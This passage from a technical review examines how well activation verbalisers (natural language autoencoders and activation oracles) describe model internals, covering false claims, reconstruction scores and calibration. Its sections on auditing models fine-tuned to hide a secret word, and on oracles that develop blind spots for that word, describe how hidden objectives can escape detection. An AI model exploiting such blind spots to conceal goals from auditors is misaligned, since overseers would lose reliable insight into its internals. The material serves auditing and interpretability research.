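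Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for how false descriptions can still produce good reconstructions. Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a few true elements like this may be enough. An NLA they trained on only the last paragraph of each summary, which covers the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may have varied with the source text in regular ways that the reconstructor learned to decode. Under the first explanation, the score depends on the truth of only a small part of the description. Under either explanation, a high FVE is weak evidence that a typical claim is true.

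In the same study, reconstruction training removed content that was the same for every activation. In another run, the researchers ended every starting description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". It disappeared within 100 training steps, about 12% of the reinforcement stage. When they had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the descriptions instead, mentions fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space in a description limited to 150 tokens without helping the reconstructor. Training doesn't create the same pressure to remove a false claim that varies with the activation, because such a claim can help the reconstructor.

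These results come from one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for its version. They still show that an NLA can score well when almost none of its claims are true, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate.

### One false claim in an otherwise unchanged description

An investigator is more likely to encounter a description that mixes true and false claims. Denamganaï tested this case by comparing genuine descriptions with near-copies that contained one false claim. The activations came from near the end of 40 real chatbot conversations, and each genuine description faced up to eight near-copies. In each comparison, the description whose rebuilt vector was closer to the true activation won. This test favours the NLA, because a human reader can't see the true activation and didn't train alongside the verbaliser.

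In one example, the description contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rival description changed only "trademark" to "copyright". A language model wrote the rivals, which kept 96% to 98% of the original wording. A judge model confirmed a change in meaning in only 48% of the rivals meant to have one false claim, and the main result uses only that 48%.

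The genuine descriptions always beat descriptions of other conversations, but they beat rivals with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. That is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%. Adding more false claims didn't clearly raise the win rate, which stayed between 56% and 64% across rivals with one, two or four altered claims. Truth may still have a weak effect, because six ways of mechanically swapping a word, without aiming to falsify anything, all gave rates between 48% and 51%.

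The geometry explains why a false claim makes so little difference. The vector rebuilt from a genuine description misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For small movements, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation of the new error:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The increase is 0.06 degrees, the same as the average that Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. Similarly, a person 22 kilometres from a town who walks 1.6 kilometres at right angles to the direction of the town ends up only about 60 metres farther away. Right angles are expected here because nearly all pairs of unrelated directions in the activations' 3,584-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. Substituting the description of another conversation added 23.86 degrees, about 400 times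 as much.

Light paraphrases that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as a false claim did. An investigator who used the score to choose between a true and a false description could easily pick the false one because its wording was closer to the verbaliser's.

The 60.2% also depends on Denamganaï's assumption that the original claims were true, and Lek and colleagues found that the source text supported few of the released Qwen NLA's claims. If the original claim was false, both versions are false, and even a perfect test for truth might do no better than 50%. Suppose the reconstructor always ranked a true claim above a false one and otherwise chose at random. Its win rate would be 60% if only a fifth of the original claims were true, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The low win rate could therefore reflect false original claims as well as a reconstructor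 that is insensitive to truth. The angles don't depend on this assumption, and they show that changing one claim hardly affects the reconstruction score.

The experiment covered one released NLA and only facts that can be checked against the conversation, so it didn't test claims about the model's plans or intentions. All the false claims were edits to existing descriptions, and results might differ for claims that a verbaliser invents itself. The reconstructor's output may also contain information that a simple distance ignores. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on that output to separate original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones. The classifier scored 0.903, against 0.533 for the distance, but Denamganaï has not yet tried it on the rival descriptions that contain false claims.

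### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Reconstruction scores may also fail to test claims about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that identifies a state by the words it is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then explains its role by saying that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words already gives the reconstructor everything it needs, deleting the explanation won't change the score. Replacing the explanation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will change the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstructed vector.

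They call a description sufficient if it contains enough information to recover the activation, and faithful if it correctly describes the role the activation plays. Reconstruction tests only sufficiency. To test faithfulness, they recommend intervention, which means changing the internal state and checking whether the model's output changes as the description predicts.

Their example comes from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is evidence that the Texas feature played a part in the original answer. By contrast, the descriptions "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" could score equally well with a reconstructor that recovers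 only the idea of Texas, although only the first hints at how the model arrived at that idea. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is an idealisation, since a real activation contains more than the idea of Texas and the two phrases wouldn't reconstruct it identically.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the source text, so their claim-deletion experiment didn't test explanations of what the model was doing. If related false claims contribute more to the reconstruction score than unrelated ones, the score may be measuring how close a claim's wording comes to the right region of activation space. True claims would then contribute most because they tend to be closest.

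One reply is that editing a description can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then steered it as in the rabbit-and-mouse experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of an activation from the system prompt. This increased odd answers more than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't name any number, so it can't have worked simply by promoting a particular word.

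Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection between the state and the answer, but dispute that the description had revealed a belief. The added vector may have acted like a new line in the prompt that introduced a penalty for even numbers, and steering a state that merely represented the instructions would have the same effect. They also point out that the evidence came from steering the model and observing its answers. The reconstruction score alone could not have provided it.

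The argument is conceptual, and it is clearest in the limiting case where the explanatory part of a description adds nothing to the reconstruction. In practice that part may add something, and true explanations might on average add more than false ones, as true claims about the source text do. The argument establishes that a good reconstruction score is not enough to show that an explanation is true, but it does not establish how often explanations are wrong.

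### A true description that earns no reward

Reconstruction can also undervalue a description that is true and informative. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with activations that consist of two numbers and have length 1. Each activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The true activation points right, and the verbaliser describes it as "horizontal". This is correct and halves the number of possibilities, giving one bit of information.

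The reconstructor has to return a single vector of length 1. If that vector points right, the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. If the vector points up, the squared error is 2 in both cases. Every other direction also gives an average of 2. Without any description, the average error over all four possibilities is 2 whatever the reconstructor returns, so the word "horizontal" does not reduce the average error.

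The general formula for the lowest achievable error is

lowest error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that receive a given description. Left and right cancel out, so μ is zero for "horizontal". The description "right or up" also leaves two possibilities, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71. The lowest error is then about 0.59. Both descriptions carry one bit, and only one of them improves the score. Dropping the requirement that the guess have length 1 doesn't help "horizontal" either, because the best guess becomes (0, 0), with an error of 1 with or without the description.

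Something similar could happen with ordinary text if praise and condemnation pointed in opposite directions. Describing a review as expressing a strong opinion, without indicating which, would be true and useful but might earn very little reward. The example shows that reward can fail to reflect how informative a description is, even with a perfect reconstructor, though it doesn't show how often this happens in real activations. It motivated Flow-NLA, a training method that Lek and colleagues designed to reward such information.

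### Whether false claims increase during training

If false claims reliably made reconstruction worse, they should become rarer as training improves the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that one would expect this from their deletion results, but they found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues report that confabulation rises with FVE. The studies differ in several ways that affect the comparison.

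| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Zhang and Turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | Claude models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, in the claim-by-claim analysis | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What counts against a description | Verifiably false claims about the source text | Contradicted and unsupported claims | Claims scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit |
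| Change during reinforcement learning | Roughly flat | Assertion risk up by at most 11 points | Accuracy down from 21% to 7.6% |

The correlations that Lek and colleagues report are high: 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. But they are correlations between FVE and an index that combines two quantities:

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

Here *R* is the assertion risk, *D* is the number of writing defects per description, and *t* is the point in training. The index starts at 1. Writing defects include unclear wording, repetition and conflicting statements.

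Most of the increase in the index probably comes from the writing defects. If the assertion risk rises from 70% to 81% and the defects rise from 0.6 to 1.5 per description, in line with the changes Lek and colleagues report, the ratios are 1.16 and 2.5, and the index reaches 1.83. The assertion risk accounts for less than a tenth of that rise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily during training, so the two groups agree about the larger part of the index. They disagree about whether the share of false claims stays level or rises by several points.

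A high correlation between FVE and the index within a training run is also weak evidence that one causes the other, because both tend to rise during training and would be correlated either way. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more confabulation.

Differences in definition probably explain only part of the disagreement. "Verifiably false" sounds narrower than "contradicted or unsupported", but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted the reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as false only because the title wasn't in the text. The starting summaries may also contribute, since Lek and colleagues used a Qwen model to write theirs and Anthropic used Claude. However, Zhang and Turner used Claude and still saw accuracy fall. Model size and description length could matter too. The two studies that found a deterioration trained NLAs for much smaller models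 than Claude Opus 4.6 and limited descriptions to 150 tokens, while Anthropic's run to about 500. Having one judge score checkpoints from both kinds of NLA would be a better test than comparing the published rates.

None of the three studies found that training made an ordinary NLA's claims more accurate, though reconstruction improved in all three. Comparisons between NLAs also suggest that better reconstruction does not ensure more accurate descriptions. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for the two Haiku models, yet it did best on four of the five tests of whether descriptions recovered known information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the target models differ too much for a clean comparison. Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA also had a higher FVE than the Opus NLA (0.70 against 0.61), but far fewer of its claims were accurate.

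## Omissions, hedging and confidence

Source texts and reconstruction scores can be used to test what a description says, but they don't show why it omits a fact or is too vague to check. For example, a description of the invented report from Bristol might leave out the winner's stay in hospital because the activation no longer holds that detail, because the verbaliser failed to extract it, or because the verbaliser extracted it but wrote something else.

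### Present, extracted or reported

An investigator can distinguish these explanations with two measurements besides the text. A linear probe tests whether the activation holds the detail. The probability the verbaliser assigns to the right word shows whether the detail affects its output.

To get that probability, the investigator gives the verbaliser the start of a sentence, such as "The winner was absent because he was in", and reads off the probability of "hospital". Since "hospital" is a fairly likely ending anyway, the investigator needs to compare this probability with the one for another activation, preferably from a near-copy of the text in which the winner was in Spain. If "hospital" has a probability of 12% with the original activation and 3% with the other one, the verbaliser has picked up something about the hospital, even if its sampled descriptions rarely mention it.

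| Why the detail is missing | Probe on the activation | Probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| The activation doesn't hold it | At chance | Same as with the near-copy |
| The verbaliser didn't extract it | Above chance | Same as with the near-copy |
| The verbaliser extracted it but wrote something else | Above chance | Higher than with the near-copy |

Neither measurement is conclusive. A probe can miss a detail that the activation holds. An unchanged probability doesn't prove that the verbaliser extracted nothing, because the detail may be present in its internal layers without affecting its choice of words. Detecting it there takes another probe.

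### Vague answers

Asking for more detail is a poor way to fix a vague answer. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) that pushing the oracles for specifics produced confident hallucinations. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles to be more specific, measured hallucination also rose at first. They attribute the rise to specific claims being easier to identify as false.

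Offering a list of possible answers works better. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested this on twenty target models, each with a different secret word. They took activations while each model read 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and asked an oracle three questions about each prompt. They did this with four oracles, collecting 6,000 answers from each. Two of the oracles were built on Qwen models and two on Google's Gemma models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

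In free text, the oracles named the right word 22% to 43% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 98% to 100% contained none of the twenty candidate words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes" instead, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B wrote nothing in 14% of cases. The researchers then computed the probability of each candidate and picked the most probable. Where the free text had named no candidate, this method found the secret word 32% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

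Generic words take probability from the correct one. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" 30%, the correct word "moon" 12%, and the other nineteen candidates 8% in total. Greedy decoding outputs "secret", but scoring only the twenty candidates gives "moon" 12/20, or 60%. Many of the vague answers therefore came from oracles that had extracted the word but did not output it. However, this scoring always picks a word from the list, so it is wrong whenever the correct word isn't on it.

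The remaining failures could have several causes, including the choice of layer. The oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway up Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 41% from three quarters of the way up. An investigator who had tried only the middle layer might have concluded that the word was absent.

Success also varied a lot between words. With activations from Qwen3-8B, the oracle's most common answer was right for 83% of the "moon" samples but only 12% of the "rock" samples. An omission is informative only if the verbaliser usually reports that kind of content when it is there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model hides a particular word, and the oracle never names that word by mistake. If the oracle doesn't name "moon", the probability that the model hides it falls to about 15%, but if the oracle doesn't name "rock", the probability falls only to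 47%.

### Oracles that miss one particular word

An oracle can also lose the ability to name a specific word because of the model it was trained on. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). The cooperative copies gave hints without saying the word, and the strict copies refused to reveal it. The training data was either entirely about the secret or half ordinary chat, which made four target models for each word and twenty in total.

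They trained an oracle on the activations of each target model, and a base oracle on those of the original Qwen3-8B. The training recipe was otherwise the same. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be the best at reading that model. The opposite happened. The clearest results come from the cooperative models whose training data was entirely about the secret:

| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
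|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| Models hiding other words | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Claude Sonnet judged which answers were close associates, such as "tree" for "leaf". Training on any secret-keeping model reduced exact recovery by 23 points, and training on one that hid the same word reduced it by another 36. Every oracle did worse on strict models, and the differences were smaller, but the matching oracles still had no reliable advantage.

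Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a cooperative model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On hint prompts, the base oracle gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The "leaf" oracle gave them 0.011 and 0.239, and the "moon" oracle gave them 0.069 and 0.143. They write that the "moon" oracle ranked "moon" below "leaf", but these figures contradict that. Compared with the base oracle, the "leaf" oracle's probability was 82% lower for "leaf" and 25% lower for "moon", while the "moon" oracle's was 55% lower for "moon" and slightly higher for "leaf". The blind spot is therefore specific to the word rather than a general inability to read the model.

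Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found similar evidence in other models. They trained oracles on secret-word models based on Gemma-2-9B. On average, these oracles were worse than a base oracle at finding the word hidden by the model they were trained on. They also used small OLMo models with a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. The oracle trained on the Italian-food model seldom detected the food preference, even in models that had acquired it through a different training method, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle trained on an ordinary model. They suggest that an oracle learns to ignore anything present in every training example. They describe their set-up as a worst case because the models already fully expressed the behaviour when oracle training began.

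### Whether the word was still there

Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the matching oracles extract the hidden word but fail to report it. Part of their evidence is that linear probes identified the word from the target models' activations with at least 98% accuracy, even when the model was answering an unrelated question such as a sum.

They caution that this may overstate how readable the word is. Activations from all twenty fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to recognise individual models rather than the five words. A stricter test would exclude some models from the training data entirely. They partly addressed this by training probes under one set of conditions and testing them under others, some of which involved different target models, and they report that the probes transferred well.

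Probes at layer 33 of 36 inside the oracles identified the five words on hint prompts with about 93% accuracy in each of the matching oracles and 94% in the base oracle. These figures average over all five words, so accuracy could be lower for one of them. But each word accounts for a fifth of the examples, so even if all 7 points of error fell on the oracle's own word, the probe would still identify that word 65% of the time (13 points out of 20), well above the 35% rate at which the matching oracles named it.

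This evidence also has weaknesses. The training and test examples again seem to have come from the same target models. The researchers also averaged the oracle's activations over the tokens of its own answer. If the oracle regularly answered "tree" for the "leaf" model, a probe could have learned to predict "leaf" from "tree", even if the oracle's activations didn't contain "leaf" itself.

The researchers also applied each oracle's final output step to its layer-33 activations to rank every token in the vocabulary. Each word ranked lower in the oracle trained on it than in the others. On hint prompts from cooperative models, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 in the base oracle, 15 to 367 in oracles trained on other words, and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle. For the other four words, the median ranks were 1 or 2 in the base oracle, 1 to 48 in oracles trained on different words, and 97 to 267 in the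 oracle trained on that word.

The best evidence that the oracles had extracted the word comes from removing the weight changes that oracle training had made, six layers at a time. Removing those in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the matching word in all five oracles, by factors of 1.5 to 3.0. For "leaf", it rose from 0.14 to 0.29. This result doesn't rely on probes, but it comes from only 20 samples per word. The researchers also tested each oracle only on the model that hid its own word. Removing the changes might have made "leaf" more probable whatever the activation, in which case some of the rise would not come from reading the activation.

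### Uncertain or confidently wrong

An oracle that fails to name the right word may be unsure, or it may be sure of a different word. Bersia and Gaintseva distinguish the two with a pair of measures, taken at the token where the oracle gives its answer. One is the entropy of the oracle's probabilities for that token. Unlike collapse entropy, it describes a single choice for a single activation. The other is the ratio

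r = p(right word) / p(most probable word)

which is 1 if the right word is the oracle's top choice and near 0 if the oracle strongly prefers another. An invented example shows why both are necessary. The unsure oracle gives twenty words 5% each. The other two give one word 90% and ten others 1% each.

| Oracle | Right word | Top word | Ratio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 3.00 nats |
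| Sure and right | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.56 nats |
| Sure and wrong | 1% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.56 nats |

The oracle that is sure and right can't be distinguished from the one that is sure and wrong by entropy alone, or from the unsure one by the ratio alone.

Entropy didn't reveal the blind spots in the experiment. When prompts tried to extract the word from strict models, the mean entropy was 5.7 nats for the base oracle and 0.2 nats for both matching and non-matching oracles. On hint prompts to cooperative models, it was 1.9 nats for the base oracle, 2.5 for the non-matching oracles and 3.1 for the matching ones. Fine-tuned oracles could be more or less certain than the base oracle, and the matching oracles' entropy was usually close to that of the non-matching oracles.

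In representative results for hint prompts to the "leaf" model, the top word's probability was 0.80 for the base oracle, 0.89 for the "moon" oracle and 0.86 for the "leaf" oracle, but the ratio was 0.78 for the first two and 0.33 for the "leaf" oracle. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.28. Since 0.28 and 0.86 add up to more than 1, they must be averages over answers, not the probabilities of two different words in a single answer. The oracle may have been confidently right about a third of the time and confidently wrong the rest. Many of the other failures were less confident, since the entropy was 0.43 nats in this example but averaged 3.1 nats for matching oracles on such prompts.

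The ratio is useful for testing an oracle on models with known secrets, but an auditor who doesn't know the right word can't compute it. The auditor also can't rely on the top word's probability as a warning, because it was slightly higher for the "leaf" oracle than for the base oracle.

### Five ways to measure confidence

When the right answer is unknown, an auditor needs some measure of how far to trust the one given. Torrielli and his co-authors compared five on the same 6,000 questions. Scoring the listed candidates gives a confidence as well as an answer, namely the chosen word's share of the probability. The other four work with free text:

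- the probability of the answer word in a greedy answer
- the share of twenty sampled answers that give the most common word
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is
- the probability of "very high" when the oracle has to rate its confidence with one of five labels

A method is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence:

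calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The last column of the table gives the range of AUCs across the four oracles when confidence is used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring listed candidates | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.131 | 0.92–0.96 |
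| Agreement over twenty samples | 0.057 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.134 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.255 | 0.131 | 0.037 | 0.151 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.425 | 0.069 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Written number | 0.582 | 0.753 | 0.783 | 0.562 | 0.40–0.53 |

Scoring the candidates had the highest AUC on every oracle and gave the most correct answers, 53% to 65%. But the method requires a candidate list that includes the correct answer, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective won't have.

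For free text, agreement was the safest choice. It didn't have the lowest calibration error on every oracle, but its highest error, 0.177, was lower than the highest error of any other free-text method. The figures in the table are for sampling at temperature 1. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied and lowers the agreement, which helps if the oracle is overconfident. On Gemma-2-9B, a temperature of 1.75 reduced the error to 0.040. The researchers chose the temperature at which average agreement matched accuracy on a few words with known answers, and five such words were enough to get close to the best setting.

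The oracles' written confidence numbers were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. Asking the same question but measuring confidence from the probabilities of five fixed labels gave an AUC above chance for all four oracles, so the oracles contained some information about their own reliability that was missing from the written numbers.

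Confidence can be well calibrated without helping a reader choose which answers to believe. For example, an oracle that is right 22% of the time and always reports 22% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The researchers showed something close to this by fitting corrections to half of the data. One type of correction cut the written confidence number's calibration error on the other half to between 0.007 and 0.017, but the number still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

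Bauer and colleagues instead filtered answers by agreement. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed on it, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but they kept answers to only 19.4% of the questions. Per hundred questions, the filter kept about 18 right answers and discarded roughly 28. It makes a reported word much more trustworthy, but an auditor can infer very little when no word is reported.

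### The agreement trap

A verbaliser's descriptions can also agree with each other because it ignores the activation. Suppose an investigator takes one activation each from the theatre report, the recipe, the tax instructions and the chess commentary, and samples twenty descriptions of each. A collapsed verbaliser writes "a theatre awards night" all eighty times. For each activation, a working one names the right subject in fourteen of the twenty descriptions and each of the three wrong subjects in two.

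| | Collapsed verbaliser | Working verbaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on each activation | 100% | 70% |
| Most common answer is right | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Calibration error | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Input dependence | 0 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Answers that pass an 80% agreement filter | 4, of which 3 are wrong | None |

The filter keeps every description from the collapsed verbaliser, which doesn't read the activation, and rejects every description from the one that reads it correctly. An investigator who relied on the agreement figures alone would choose the wrong verbaliser. Recalibration wouldn't help either, because lowering the collapsed verbaliser's confidence from 100% to 25% would bring its calibration error to zero without making its descriptions depend on the activation.

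Agreement is therefore evidence only if the investigator has shown that the descriptions depend on the activation. Torrielli's experiment meets this condition. Without activations, an oracle's input would be identical for all twenty secret words, so its accuracy could be at most 5%. Every oracle exceeded 5% with every method.

Even then, some sampling methods make agreement meaningless. Power sampling, for example, strongly favours an oracle's most probable answers. At the strongest setting tested, all ten runs ended on the same answer as greedy decoding, so agreement was 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. The calibration error was between 0.49 and 0.72.

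The answers also have to depend on the activation for the kind of content in question. The "leaf" oracle's answers clearly depend on the activation, since it can name other words. But its top word had an average probability of 0.86 on the "leaf" model, so about 17 of 20 samples at temperature 1 would typically agree, usually on a wrong word. Similarly, samples from the oracle that kept answering 10 and 12 to arithmetic problems could have agreed on every problem. Before trusting agreement about a number, an investigator should check that the answer changes when the activation comes from a different sum.

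## How training causes these failures and which changes reduce them

Confidence scores and claim checks help readers decide which claims to distrust, but a verbaliser will keep making false claims unless its training changes. In NLAs, most of the problem exists before reinforcement learning starts. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models, reinforcement learning raised the assertion risk by at most 11 points, to around 80%, so at least two-thirds of the assessed claims must already have been bad when the verbaliser had only learned to imitate summaries.

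### Imitating a writer who has seen the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made their starting summaries by showing Claude Opus 4.5 a truncated text and asking which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbaliser to write the same summary from the activation alone. Claude could read every name in the text, but the activation may not encode all of them.

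Suppose an activation shows that the text concerns a minister at the Joseon court but not which one, and that ten ministers are equally likely. The verbaliser is trained to make Claude's summaries as probable as possible, and those summaries always give a name, so training pushes it to give each name a probability of 10%. A sampled description then names one of the ten ministers and is wrong nine times out of ten. "A minister whose name is unclear" would be accurate, but the verbaliser never learns to write that because Claude's summaries don't contain such phrases. This account is an inference from how imitation training works, but it fits the finding that descriptions get themes right more often than names.

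The invented quotations probably arise in a similar way. The prompt encouraged Claude to include examples from the text, and Claude's summary of a passage about a Joseon purge correctly quotes the line "What is their crime?" from it. If a verbaliser has learned to include quotations but can't recover the words, it has to make them up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt deliberately "leads the witness" by telling Claude to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" rather than summarise the text. They accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. A description of the text as one that "requires completion of the dynasty name" may reflect an expectation the verbaliser read from the activation, or just the style of Claude's summaries. They used mostly pretraining-like text at this stage, partly because it contains no assistant whose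 motives Claude might speculate about.

### Learning from better and worse reconstructions

In Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization (AVPO), Zhao and colleagues train their verbaliser on the source text instead of a summary. An inverter first rebuilds the source text from the last token's activation, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. If an answer is wrong, an investigator can read the rebuilt text and see whether the mistake was already there.

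Plain imitation works poorly here too, because it gives a name no more weight than any other token. Zhao and colleagues therefore sample eight reconstructions of each activation and score them:

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G measures whether the question-answering model can recover the gist from the reconstruction, and D measures whether it can recover a detail. A is the F1 score for proper nouns and numbers, which combines precision (the share of those in the reconstruction that are correct) with recall (the share of those in the source that the reconstruction recovers). If the source names Bristol and Nair, a reconstruction that names Bristol and Marsh has precision and recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.5. A reconstruction that names only Bristol has an F1 of 0.67, so omitting a name scores higher than inventing one.

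The inverter then learns by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a high-scoring reconstruction more probable relative to a low-scoring one. The comparison with low-scoring reconstructions seems essential. In a test with Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on only the preferred reconstructions raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.257, while one round of DPO with the same rewards raised it to 0.334.

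On texts of up to 64 tokens, AVPO beat the best earlier verbaliser by up to 17.1 points on gist and 9.3 on detail. Both results came from reading activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the inverter was a small Qwen model for gist and Llama itself for detail. Qwen3-32B supplied the training rewards and also judged the final answers, so the inverters may have learned to produce answers that Qwen3-32B scores highly. But when GPT-4.1-mini judged how well they recovered the intent of harmful requests, the score still rose from 0.64 before DPO to 0.77 after it, compared with 0.66 for the best earlier verbaliser.

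The drawbacks include much more repetition within the reconstructions and the loss of some details. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. The last column gives the results when the question-answering model had no text to read.

| | Earlier trained verbalisers | AVPO before DPO | AVPO after four rounds | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a patient's name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
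| Gave the right name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Gave the age within two years | 32–39% | 49% | 27% | 20% |
| Gave the right sex | 99–100% | 96% | 70% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names than the earlier verbalisers, but preference training was not the cause, because the rate was even lower before DPO. The more likely reason is that AVPO reconstructs the text without being prompted for a name. Preference training made the reconstructions useless for identifying a patient's sex, since answers based on them were no better than answers given without any text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rewards seldom concerned such attributes.

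### Questions that an oracle can answer

Training can teach activation oracles to guess. Bauer and colleagues criticise LatentQA, the standard set of training questions and answers, for asking about details of complicated prompts that often can't be retrieved from the activations. An oracle trained on such questions can still lower its training loss by guessing a likely answer, which could encourage confabulation, or by writing something general enough to fit many answers, which could encourage vagueness.

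Their replacement starts from the target model's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second part. The oracle has to answer it using activations from the first part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if the model has just set up an equation, the question might be which method it will try next.

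Replacing LatentQA with these questions alone raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Bauer and colleagues also trained on the target model's own reasoning instead of web text, supplied activations from five adjacent layers and doubled the strength of the injected activation. All the changes together raised the score to 0.435. The score for specific, checkable answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Stronger injection barely improved the overall score but raised the score for avoiding hallucination from 79% to 85%. The oracle also hallucinated less as it received activations from more tokens.

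The new questions may not be answerable from activations, because Sonnet judges this by reading the text. The oracle could also be predicting the rest of the reasoning the way someone reading the text would. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task with the preceding text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well, though they don't regard this as strong evidence.

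They had less success when they trained against hallucination and vagueness directly. DPO often led to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They also tried reinforcement learning with a list of criteria, including whether the answer changed when the activations came from a different context. This improved some scores and worsened others. They blame the judge models, which couldn't reliably distinguish good oracle answers from bad ones. This may be why DPO worked better for Zhao and colleagues, whose judge only had to compare answers with a source text.

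Training an oracle too much on one task can also stop it from responding to the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles to reproduce the tokens before an activation, then fine-tuned them on LatentQA. In one evaluation, the oracles trained on two or three million examples of the first task output attempted reconstructions of the text instead of answering the question.

### Changing what the reconstruction reward measures

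Reinforcement learning could in principle correct the guesses that an NLA picks up from its starting summaries, but the reward for doing so is small. Judging by the angles in Denamganaï's tests, falsifying one claim raised the squared error by only about half a per cent, far less than a light paraphrase did. A verbaliser can therefore raise its reward much more by finding the right wording than by correcting "copyright" to "trademark".

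The form of the reward can also affect the writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to the error in their reward, originally to limit the effect of a few extreme activations. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but made the writing substantially better and more coherent at the same FVE.

Flow-NLA, from Lek and colleagues, makes a larger change. An ordinary reconstructor has to return one best guess, so a true description such as "horizontal" earns nothing when the activations it allows cancel out. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, and the description helps it remove the noise. The noisy copy is

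x_t = a_t x + b_t ε

where x is the activation after a fixed rescaling, ε is random noise, and a_t² + b_t² = 1. A larger b_t means more noise.

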